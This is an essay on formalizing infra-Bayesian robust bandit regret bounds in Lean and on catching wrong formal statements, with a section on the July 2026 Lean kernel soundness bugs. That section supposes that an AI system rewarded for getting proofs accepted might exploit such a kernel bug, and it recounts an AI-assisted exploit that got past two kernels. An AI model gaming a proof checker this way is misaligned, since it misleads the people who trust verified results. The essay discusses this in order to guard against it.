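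This algorithm wastes rounds when an arm turns out badly, because it waits for the end of the block even if the first few outcomes are far from anything plausible. The second algorithm replaces the sharp boundary of the ellipsoid with a penalty. It picks the arm that maximizes

$$U(x) = \min_{y \in D} \big[\, r(x,y) + \lambda\, p_V(x,y) \,\big],$$

so an outcome without much support still counts, but at a discount. After each round, the learner averages the outcomes so far in the block. When the number of rounds times *p_V* at that average reaches 1, it ends the block and adds *nwwᵀ* to *V*, where *n* is now the length of that block. A big surprise ends a block almost immediately, while a small one has to persist.

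A block of length *n* then has regret of at most about *λ* + *n*/*λ*. There are at most about log *T* blocks, and their lengths add up to *T*, so the total regret is at most about *λ* log *T* + *T*/*λ*. With *λ* = √*T*, this is of order √*T* up to logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, √*T* is 1,000 and *T*^(2/3) is 10,000. No learner can improve on √*T* by more than logarithmic factors, because robust linear bandits include stochastic linear bandits, for which √*T* is a known lower bound.

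### Where fast learning stops

Kosoy and Pathak also proved that several small generalizations are NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for any of them would give fast algorithms for many problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Most of these proofs concern *planning*, which means finding the best arm when the true hypothesis is known. A fast learner would also give a fast planner, because one can simulate the game, give the learner the worst outcome for each arm it plays, and return the arm from a randomly chosen round. If the average regret is small, that arm is probably close to the best.

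The disc example helps explain one of the results. Suppose the single number *x* is replaced by a point in a cube, so that each of several coordinates is between −1 and 1. Each coordinate belongs to a node in a network, and the mean of *u* has one entry for each link, proportional to the difference between the coordinates at its two ends. The reward is again *s*, so the best arm is the one that makes *u* longest, and some corner of the cube achieves this. A corner gives every node either 1 or −1, which divides the nodes into two groups, and the length of *u* depends only on the number of links between the groups. Finding the best arm therefore solves MAX-CUT, a standard NP-hard problem. This construction doesn't apply to a ball, because a ball has no corners.

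| Change to the linear class | Result |
|---|---|
| Arms form a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional analogue) | Still easy, since only the corners matter and there are few of them |
| Arms form a general polytope, such as a cube | NP-hard |
| Outcomes form a simplex | NP-hard |
| The coefficients of the outcome depend on the arm | NP-hard |

Fast planning doesn't guarantee fast learning either. In the paper's last example, each hypothesis is a secret group of *k* nodes, and the best arm is naming that group, so planning is trivial. But the adversary can show the learner the same network in every round. If that network contains a *clique*, a group of *k* nodes all linked to one another, a learner with low regret has to find one, which is also NP-hard.

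### What the regret proof needs

The regret bound and the running time are separate claims, and a formal project can prove the first without the second. The best statement to formalize is the explicit inequality in Kosoy and Pathak's appendix, since "order √*T* up to logarithms" hides constants that Lean would need anyway. With both balls rescaled to radius 1, it holds with probability at least 1 − *δ*:

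$$T V^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t,y_t) \;\le\; 4\lambda (J+1) + \frac{G^2 B^2\, T}{4\lambda}.$$

Here *J* is *q* log₂(1 + 3*T*/*q*), rounded up. *G* is √3(1 + 1/*S*) times the length of *b*, and *B*² grows with *J*, with the dimension of the outcomes, and with log(*T*/*δ*). These constants make the bound loose. Regret can never exceed 2*T*, but in the disc example, with *S* = 0.6 and Kosoy and Pathak's choice of *δ*, the bound is above 2*T* until *T* reaches about half a trillion. The theorem describes how regret grows, and the learner may do much better than the bound in practice.

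**Credal sets.** This proof needs little of the general theory. Each hypothesis restricts only the mean, and the reward is linear, so the lower expectation over *h*\*(*x*) is the smallest value of *r*(*x*, *y*) for *y* in *K*(*x*). After that lemma, the argument is about points in a ball. A formalizer could avoid defining credal sets by stating the theorem for every environment whose means satisfy the equations, much as DeepMind's debate theorem quantifies over dishonest strategies. This wouldn't work for Appel and Kosoy's results, because their algorithm's estimates can be credal sets and their proofs use distances between such sets.

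**A random process with an adaptive adversary.** Lean already has a good foundation here. Degenne and Rauber, in *Bandit algorithms in Lean*, proved regret bounds for two standard algorithms, Explore-Then-Commit and UCB. UCB adds a bonus to each arm's average reward that shrinks as the learner plays the arm more often. The project seems to have grown into a broader library called Lean Machine Learning. As Lean Machine Learning's *Defining an Algorithm* explains, an environment there is a sequence of Markov kernels that take the whole history and the latest action to a distribution over feedback. The UCB theorem uses environments that ignore the history, but the definition allows an adversary that remembers everything. The extra condition for a robust bandit is short:

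```lean
def Consistent {α R : Type*} [MeasurableSpace α] [MeasurableSpace R]
    (h : α → Set (Measure R)) (env : Environment α R) : Prop :=
  (∀ a, env.ν0 a ∈ h a) ∧
    ∀ n past a, env.feedback n (past, a) ∈ h a
```

The first line of the condition covers the opening round and the second covers the rest. The condition is Appel and Kosoy's definition of an environment consistent with a hypothesis. It also allows an adversary that picks its distribution at random, because a mixture of distributions from a credal set is still in the set. Regret would need a new definition, since the library's definition compares the learner with the arm that has the highest true mean.

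The library also requires the learner's choice of arm to be a measurable function of the history. For UCB, which has finitely many arms, a measurable version of "pick the best" is enough. Kosoy and Pathak's learner chooses from a ball, and the general theorem for that case, measurable selection, is still on a Mathlib to-do list. The proof can avoid that theorem if the learner goes through a fixed list of the arms with rational coordinates and picks the first whose score is within 1/*T* of the maximum. Kosoy and Pathak already show that an error of this size adds at most 1 to the total regret.

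The proof needs a concentration bound on the gap between the average outcome in a block and the average of the true means. The adversary can react to the past, so the outcomes aren't independent and the usual law of large numbers doesn't apply. But given the past, each outcome's deviation from its mean has expectation zero, which is enough for the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality. Because the learner looks at the outcomes to decide when to end a block, Kosoy and Pathak apply the inequality to every stretch of rounds at once. There are at most *T*² stretches, so this adds only a logarithmic factor.

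Degenne added Azuma–Hoeffding to Mathlib in 2025, according to *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025). That paper proves two related inequalities for independent variables. Degenne mentioned on the Lean forum that Mathlib's version is for *sub-Gaussian* variables, whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Bounded variables are sub-Gaussian by Hoeffding's lemma. *AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) formalizes more advanced tools for statistical learning theory, such as concentration for smooth functions of Gaussian variables, but this theorem doesn't need them.

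**A determinant argument.** The claim that there are only about log *T* blocks comes from watching the determinant of *V*. When a block ends, *n* *wᵀV*⁻¹*w* is at least 1, so

$$\det(V + n\,w w^{T}) = \det(V)\,\big(1 + n\,w^{T} V^{-1} w\big) \ge 2 \det(V).$$

*V* starts as the identity, with determinant 1, so after *J* completed blocks its determinant is at least 2ᴶ. The trace of *V*, the sum of its eigenvalues, is at most *q* + 3*T* because *w* has squared length at most 3. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so by the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means it is at most (1 + 3*T*/*q*)^*q*. In the disc example, *q* = 4, so a million rounds contain at most 78 completed blocks.

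*Accelerated Dopant Screening in Oxide Semiconductors via Multi-Fidelity Contextual Bandits* (2026) contains a Lean proof of a regret bound for OFUL, an algorithm for ordinary linear bandits that also relies on determinants. The proof assumes 12 facts about matrices as axioms, including the identity displayed above. That identity can instead be proved by factoring out *V*, which leaves det(*I* + *nV*⁻¹*wwᵀ*), and then using det(*I* + *AB*) = det(*I* + *BA*) to reduce this to a single number. Comparator would reject the 12 axioms unless someone had permitted them.

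Given these pieces, the work could be done in two stages. The first would prove, without using probability, that the regret is at most the stated bound if the averages are close to the means on every stretch of rounds. The second would prove that the averages are close with high probability. *Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge* (2026) completes something like the first stage in Lean, where it checks its algebra and no-regret argument, but proves its probabilistic statements on paper. For robust bandits, checking only the first stage would leave the adversary's adaptivity unchecked, because it enters through the second.

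The proof assistant Isabelle also has some of this material. *Discrete Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm in HOL* (Faber, 2025) verifies regret bounds for UCB, and *Concentration Inequalities* (Karayel and Tan, 2026) collects inequalities such as Bernstein's and McDiarmid's.

### A first result with finitely many arms

There is a much shorter route to a machine-checked bound for robust bandits with finitely many arms, because these problems reduce to ordinary adversarial bandits, as Kosoy and Pathak note. Hindsight regret compares the learner with the arm that did best. The arm with the highest guaranteed value would have earned at least *V*\* per round on average, so the best arm in hindsight did at least as well in expectation. Any bound on expected hindsight regret is therefore also a bound on robust regret.

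*An Efficient Minimax-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial m-Set Bandits* (Bacchiocchi, Cesari and Colomboni, 2026) pairs a hindsight bound of this kind with a Lean formalization. The learner picks *m* of *d* items each round, so *m* = 1 is the ordinary bandit with *d* arms. In that case, its regret is of order √(*dT* log(*d*/*δ*)) with probability at least 1 − *δ*.

The adversary in a standard adversarial bandit fixes the losses for all arms before the learner randomly draws one, while the adversary in a robust bandit picks a distribution after seeing the arm. To connect the two, we can have the robust adversary choose a distribution for each arm in advance, then draw an outcome for every arm and show the learner only one. A formal proof would have to construct this larger random process. A bound obtained this way wouldn't extend to a ball of arms, which has infinitely many arms and where only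 the linear structure makes learning possible.

### The polynomial-time claim

To run the second algorithm, the learner has to find an arm that maximizes *U*(*x*), which is a minimum over outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak use Sion's minimax theorem, which Mathlib has, to rewrite that minimum as a maximum over an auxiliary vector *z*. This leaves a single maximization over *x* and *z* with six quadratic constraints. The problem isn't concave, because the objective contains a product of *x* and *z*, so standard methods could get stuck at a local maximum. But Daniel Bienstock proved in 2016 that when the number of quadratic constraints is fixed, an algorithm can get within *ε* of the maximum in time polynomial in the size of the input and log(1/*ε*).

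The rest of the argument is about rounding. Bienstock's algorithm can violate each constraint slightly, so the learner has to repair its answer and limit the length of every stored number, and the proof has to establish that none of this affects the rate. Sion's theorem is needed only for this part, so a project that checks only the regret bound can omit the theorem.

A formal proof that the learner is fast would need a model of running time, and Kosoy and Pathak count operations on bits. Lean doesn't assign running times to functions. A learner can be defined in Lean as choosing "some arm that maximizes *U*" without any method for finding that arm, and the regret theorem would still be true of it. Bienstock's theorem would also have to be formalized or assumed. If the definition of a fast learner required only that average regret tend to 0, a slow algorithm could qualify by delaying its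 long computations until *T* was so large that their running time counted as polynomial in *T*. Kosoy and Pathak therefore require regret of at most *T*^(1−*α*) times a polynomial in the problem's size, for some fixed *α* above 0.

A reasonable compromise would be to treat the solver as an oracle and count the learner's calls to it, as the DeepMind team did with queries in its debate proof. The learner needs one call per block, so the determinant argument already bounds the number of calls, which is at most 79 in a million rounds in the disc example. The hardness results can be split in a similar way. Proving that the best guaranteed value on the cube encodes the largest cut takes ordinary algebra, and only the last step, from there to NP-hardness, requires complexity classes.

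### AI's part in the proofs and what a formal check would add

Kosoy and Pathak disclose that AI contributed to both the mathematics and the writing. They proved the hardness results and the *T*^(2/3) bound mostly themselves, with some help from GPT models in finding relevant literature. They then gave their accumulated notes to GPT-6 Astra, which improved the bound to √*T*. AI models drafted the appendix proofs from their notes and detailed writing guidelines, and Kosoy and Pathak gave feedback over many rounds of revision. They wrote most of the main text themselves.

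The appendix gives complete proofs with explicit constants, and none of this is a reason to doubt the theorem. One reason to formalize it anyway is bookkeeping. Formalizing *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026), a machine learning theory paper, showed that a definition in an earlier draft differed from the appendix by an additive constant. The conclusions survived, but combining the two formulas would have given a wrong number. Kosoy and Pathak's rounding arguments contain many constants of this kind, and one lemma reuses the proof of another "with three changes". In Lean, the shared part would become a single lemma with its assumptions written out.

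A formal proof would also make the theorem easier to extend. Kosoy and Pathak hope to adapt their techniques to Appel and Kosoy's more general setting. Someone who replaced the ball of outcomes with another shape could see which lemmas still compile. The regret proof uses the ball's convexity and size in several places. The formula for the worst outcome in a given direction depends on the ball's roundness, but it appears only in the part about running time.

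Lean Machine Learning's *Roadmap* lists an AI formalization of a bandit or online learning paper among its goals for the first year. The √*T* regret bound would be a good candidate because formalizing it would require only one new condition on environments, one new definition of regret, and a proof of about two pages on paper.

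## Judging whether the formal statement is the right one

A Lean proof of the √*T* bound would be only as useful as its definitions of regret and the adversary. If one of those definitions is wrong, the kernel will still accept the proof, but it will prove a different theorem. Garg found that mistranslated statements were the most common errors in EconCSLib, a library of formalized research papers. Even the statements that the Annals of Mathematics team had reviewed by hand contained some mistakes.

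### Zero as a default value

In Mathlib, the infimum of a set of real numbers defaults to 0 if the set is empty or has no lower bound. Suppose a user entering Ellsberg's urn correctly gives red probability 1/3 but mistakenly gives "black or yellow" probability 1/3 too. No distribution satisfies both constraints, so the credal set is empty and every gamble has a lower expectation of 0. That is correct for a bet on black but wrong for a sure payoff of 5. Unbounded payoffs can also produce a wrong value of 0. If a player knows nothing about a natural number *n* and loses *n*, the expected loss has no upper bound, but Lean would give this gamble the same value as doing nothing. Requiring gambles to be bounded prevents this error.

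A nonempty credal set can also give a wrong answer, because of Lean's notation. Let `K` be a credal set and `expect P f` the expected value of *f* under *P*:

```lean
⨅ P ∈ K, expect P f      -- the smaller of 0 and the lower expectation
⨅ P : K, expect P.1 f    -- the lower expectation, if K is nonempty
```

In Lean, the first line means two nested infima, one over all distributions *P* and one over proofs that *P* is in `K`, even though it looks like the textbook formula. If *P* is outside `K`, there are no such proofs, so the inner infimum is 0. The outer infimum then includes that 0 along with the expected values for distributions in `K`. A lemma in Mathlib gives the general rule, which applies whenever `K` leaves out at least one distribution.

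The first definition gives the 3-6-0 gamble on Ellsberg's urn a value of 0 instead of 1. It also gives all four of Ellsberg's bets a value of 0, so the maximin rule ranks them equally. But it gives the right value to any gamble whose lower expectation is negative. It also satisfies positive homogeneity and superlinearity and fails only the axiom about sure gains, so someone could prove many lemmas with it before noticing the error.

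Mathlib's documentation, as reproduced on LeanSearch, calls these defaults junk values and describes how adding a top and a bottom element to an order removes them. In the extended real numbers, the infimum of an empty set is +∞, which is clearly not a price. But extended reals are awkward to add and subtract, so theorems may be easier to state with a greatest lower bound, much as MathFin's risk theorem uses a least upper bound.

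### Assumptions that do too much

A theorem can be true just because its hypotheses include the conclusion. For example, a formalizer might define a structure called `LearnableClass` and make one of its fields the claim that optimal policies have vanishing regret. The learnability theorem would then have a one-line proof. Listing the axioms wouldn't reveal this, because hypotheses aren't axioms. The same is true of the conditional version of Wakker's theorem by Li and colleagues. Sometimes people do this openly. Coelho describes StochBench, a set of 450 graduate problems on random processes, 336 of which take the required properties as hypotheses because Lean lacked the theory to derive them.

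Contradictory hypotheses are worse, since anything follows from a contradiction. MathFin once had a theorem whose hypothesis nothing could satisfy, so it had no content. The theorem is about a model in which an asset's price moves up or down by a fixed factor at each of *n* steps, and the option price converges to the Black–Scholes price as *n* grows. The library's automatic checks missed the mistake, but a review found it. The corrected theorem comes with a lemma that gives a simple condition under which the hypothesis holds. The theorem also assumes the absence of arbitrage only for positive *n*. Including *n* = 0 would make the hypothesis impossible to satisfy, because Lean sets *T*/0 to 0. The two factors would then be equal, but the absence of arbitrage requires the interest rate to lie strictly between them.

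The same thing could happen with robust bandits. In the disc example, no positive *S* satisfies the transversality condition when the coefficient is 1, so a regret bound that assumed such an *S* would be vacuous. The contradiction may also come from variables and assumptions declared earlier in the Lean file, outside the theorem's text. In a forum thread of Buzzard's, Jason Rute warned about proofs that look convincing only because of inconsistent variables placed before the theorem.

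The best way to catch a wrong formal statement is to test it on a simple example. Li and colleagues wrote a condition requiring one fixed difference in utility to equal every prescribed value. They noticed the mistake when they tried the condition on a small additive model, and corrected it by letting the reference pair vary.

### Signs, topologies and adversaries

Kosoy and Appel's definitions use payoffs, but Gelb's learnability theorem uses losses. With losses, the worst case is the largest expected loss. Someone who switches to losses but still takes the minimum over the credal set defines an agent that assumes the best case. If the loss on each of Ellsberg's bets is $100 minus the payoff, the smallest expected loss is about $67 for red and $33 for black, so the agent bets on black. It also prefers "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". Both choices are the reverse of the popular ones.

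The word "closed" is also ambiguous, because in Lean it refers to whichever topology comes with the type, and the theorem's text doesn't show which. Credal sets should be closed under weak convergence. A plausible alternative is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. On the natural numbers with the point ∞ added, the point masses at 1, 2, 3 and so on converge weakly to the point mass at ∞, but their total variation distance from it is always 1. The set of distributions that give ∞ probability 0 is closed in total variation but not weakly. If a gamble pays 1/(*n* + 1) at *n*, its expected payoff has infimum 0 over this set, but no distribution in the set attains it.

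With the wrong topology, the theorem that every closed credal set on a compact space contains a worst distribution is false, so any attempt to prove it will fail. The mistake is more dangerous in a theorem that concludes that some set is closed, because the theorem becomes weaker and easier to prove. Tests on urn examples can't expose the mistake, because the two topologies agree when there are finitely many states.

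Weakening the adversary also makes a theorem easier to prove. Explore-Then-Commit, one of the algorithms that Degenne and Rauber verified, tries each arm for a while and then commits to the one with the best average. Its regret bound assumes that each arm's mean is fixed. Suppose arm A's mean can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9 and arm B's anywhere from 0.5 to 0.6. A robust bandit's adversary can hold A at 0.9 until the learner commits to it and then drop it to 0.4. From then on the learner earns 0.1 less per round than B guarantees, so its regret grows in proportion to *T*. If a formal definition made the adversary pick one distribution per arm for the whole game, Lean would accept a proof that Explore-Then-Commit does well in robust bandits.

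The order of quantifiers matters too. The theorem worth proving is that a single learner has low regret under every hypothesis. If the learner can be chosen separately for each hypothesis, the statement is almost trivial, because the learner can play the arm with the highest guaranteed value under that hypothesis.

### An acceptance procedure

Five steps would catch most of these mistakes:

1. Prove that some concrete example satisfies all the theorem's hypotheses.
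2. Prove that a credal set with one member gives the ordinary expected value.
3. Reproduce numbers that someone has worked out by hand.
4. List the axioms that the proof uses.
5. Have a person who didn't write the formal statement compare it with the source.

The second and third steps can be short theorems that stay in the library permanently, so that a later change to a definition can't break them unnoticed:

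```lean
theorem lowerExp_singleton (p f : Ω → ℝ) :
    lowerExp {p} f = ∑ ω, p ω * f ω
theorem ellsberg : lowerExp urn ![3, 6, 0] = 1
theorem ellsberg_neg : lowerExp urn ![-3, -6, 0] = -5
```

No single test is enough. The table shows the result each test would give under several faulty definitions. For the one-member set, the gamble pays 3, 6 and 0 on three equally likely colours.

| Definition | One member | Ellsberg's urn | Ellsberg's urn, payoffs negated |
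|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 1 | −5 |
| Infimum written with `P ∈ K` | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Largest expected value instead of smallest | 3 | 5 | −1 |
| Risk of a loss, without the outer minus sign | −3 | −1 | 5 |
| Contradictory constraints on the urn | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A project on infinite histories should add a test with infinitely many states, such as the point masses that converge to ∞. A project on bandits should prove that its definition of an adversary includes the one that defeats Explore-Then-Commit.

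For the fourth step, Lean's `#print axioms` command should list nothing beyond the three standard axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. If `sorryAx` appears, some proof is unfinished, possibly in another file.

The fifth step is the hardest to arrange. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* advises that a Lean expert must confirm that the statement matches the claim, unless Mathlib already has the statement, because anyone can define something complicated, name it `TheRiemannHypothesis` and prove it. Mathlib's maintainers have checked its versions of several famous conjectures, but nobody has done this for infra-Bayesian theorems. The reviewer would need to know both Lean and the theory. In August 2026, What's new's *Palomar* announced a registry of Lean-verified results, also called Palomar, which is meant to help readers who aren't Lean experts judge such claims.

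### How MathFin and EconCSLib check their statements

MathFin states its coherent-risk theorem in a separate file, `Challenge.lean`, along with a statement that some example satisfies the hypothesis. The file imports only Mathlib, so a reader can judge the statement without studying the rest of the library. A second file, `Solution.lean`, contains the proofs. It also has to prove that its conversion between sign conventions is right, because the challenge is about positions and the library is about losses.

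*formal-mathfin* describes a check that runs once a month and whenever either file changes. Comparator compares the theorem statements in the two files and rejects any proof that relies on a nonstandard axiom. Six kernels must then accept the proofs. An infra-Bayesian project could copy this arrangement, with a challenge file that defines credal sets and a-measures directly from Mathlib.

MathFin also labels its weaker results. Of its 804 entries, 766 are full proofs, 18 restate a theorem from another library, and 20 are "reduced cores", which prove less than their names suggest. Eleven of the reduced cores assume a structure whose fields include the textbook conclusion, three assume some other unproved result, and six cover only special cases. The law of the iterated logarithm for Brownian motion is among the eleven. Without the label, someone searching the library by name would think MathFin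 had proved it. The labels also need checking, since the project's description gives 19 reduced cores in one place and 20 in another.

EconCSLib relies more on AI reviewers. A language model that hasn't seen the paper translates each definition and theorem statement in a short file back into ordinary mathematical notation, and a second model judges whether the translation is equivalent to the original. A further audit checks how the statements fit together, because early reviews missed changes in meaning between statements. The reviewing model can also flag a case as uncertain and pass it to a person.

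Garg acknowledges that the reviewers are agents of the same kind as the one that wrote the Lean code, so they may share its mistakes. People can record their own verdicts on a dashboard, but had rarely done so by July 2026. Readers of the short file must also trust the definitions it refers to. One theorem in it depends on the library's own definition of convexity, and Garg admits being unable to tell whether the Lean definition of Thompson sampling, a standard learning algorithm, is right. The project, since renamed, now also supplies a packet that collects the source and the Lean material for human review, according to Reservoir's *AppliedModelingLib*.

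Back-translation would probably catch a weakened adversary, but could easily miss the faulty infimum. A model would most likely translate `⨅ P ∈ K, expect P f` as "the infimum over *P* in *K* of the expected value of *f*", which matches the source exactly. Computing the value for Ellsberg's urn would expose the mistake.

### The soundness bugs of July 2026

All of this assumes that the kernel accepts only valid proofs. In July 2026, two bugs showed that it sometimes didn't. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could use this bug to make the kernel accept a proof of anything, but only by running in the same process as the kernel, where cruder attacks were already possible. Comparator wasn't affected, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026).

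The second bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that exploited a gap in how the kernel checked nested inductive types, such as a tree whose nodes contain lists of trees. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) explains that the exploit worked even against comparator. The independently written kernel nanoda didn't have this bug, but Kumar's proof got past it through a different one, which nanoda's developers had only just fixed. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of a contradiction on 28 July, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour after the report.

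De Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* describes the bug as an implementation mistake that left Lean's underlying logic unaffected. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* was more critical, but acknowledged that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too. The Lean FRO promised more testing and more independent kernels. More kernels help because a false proof has to pass all of them, but Kumar showed that it was possible for one to pass two.

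For infra-Bayesian theorems, a wrong definition is a much greater risk than a kernel bug. Nobody is likely to accidentally write a proof that exploits nested inductive types, but an AI system rewarded for getting proofs accepted might find such a trick. A project that uses AI-written proofs should therefore run comparator in its strictest mode, with up-to-date kernels. Results like Kosoy and Pathak's also have proofs on paper, so one of them could be false despite a Lean proof of the right statement only if both the paper proof and the kernel were wrong. A theorem whose only proof is millions of lines of AI-written Lean has no such backup. Comparator doesn't help if the challenge file is wrong, and the Lean Language Reference lists this among the risks that remain after every other check.

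### Whether the maximin rule is a good guide

A correct formal theorem about the maximin rule doesn't establish that anyone should follow the rule. The main objection is that it is too cautious. Suppose arm A's mean reward is between 0.49 and 0.9, and arm B's is exactly 0.5. The rule picks B, giving up a possible gain of 0.4 per round to avoid a possible loss of 0.01. A single far-fetched distribution in the credal set can decide the choice, however many others favor the other arm. The infra-Bayesian agent that Aryal and colleagues tested gave up reward in this way when nearly all worlds were safe.

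Defenders of the rule can reply that it is only as cautious as the credal set. If there is good evidence that A's mean isn't near 0.49, the set shouldn't include such low values. An infra-Bayesian agent can also spread prior probability over several credal sets. Suppose A guarantees 0.6 under the main hypothesis and 0 under a far-fetched one, while B guarantees 0.5 under both. If the agent merges the two hypotheses into one credal set, it values A at 0 and picks B. If it keeps them separate and gives the far-fetched one a prior probability of 1%, it values A at 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594 and picks A.

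A Bayesian may object that this brings back the priors that credal sets were supposed to avoid, and that an agent able to put a probability on each hypothesis could put one on everything. The usual answer is that evidence sometimes supports rough weights for broad hypotheses but not for the details within them, and that an arbitrary prior over those details could determine the decision. The case for caution is strongest when mistakes are irreversible. In the mostly risky worlds that Aryal and colleagues simulated, the infra-Bayesian agent suffered catastrophe far less often than a Bayesian agent whose prior was badly wrong. But a Bayesian agent with an accurate prior did just as well, so the argument depends on how often designers would get the prior wrong.

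Other rules for credal sets are less cautious. Under *maximality*, one option beats another only if the difference between their payoffs has a positive lower expectation. For Ellsberg's bets on red and black, the expected difference runs from about −$33 to $33, so neither beats the other and the rule permits both. This avoids excessive caution but doesn't help someone choose between the bets. A formal library of lower expectations would support either rule, so its value doesn't depend on which rule is right.

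### Whether a real AI system meets the assumptions

Infra-Bayesian guarantees assume that at least one of the agent's hypotheses is correct about everything it specifies. Lean can check what follows from that assumption, but only evidence about the world can support it.

The learnability theorem also assumes that some family of policies can learn every hypothesis on the list. Irreversible actions can make this impossible. Suppose that under one hypothesis, pressing a button on the first step ruins everything afterwards, and under another, *not* pressing it does. The agent has to choose before it has any evidence, so no policy has vanishing regret under both. The theorem then gives no guarantee, even though this is the kind of situation people worry about with powerful AI.

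The agent in the theorem also differs from any system that somebody builds. The robust-bandit learner knows its reward function exactly, whereas specifying what an AI system should pursue is a large part of the alignment problem. The learnability theorem is about policies that are exactly optimal for a prior, and finding such policies may take far too much computation. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks that developers train on data and rewards, and nothing in that training makes them compute lower expectations. To apply a theorem to such a system, someone would have to show that the system behaves enough like the ideal agent, and that the theorem still holds for an approximate match.
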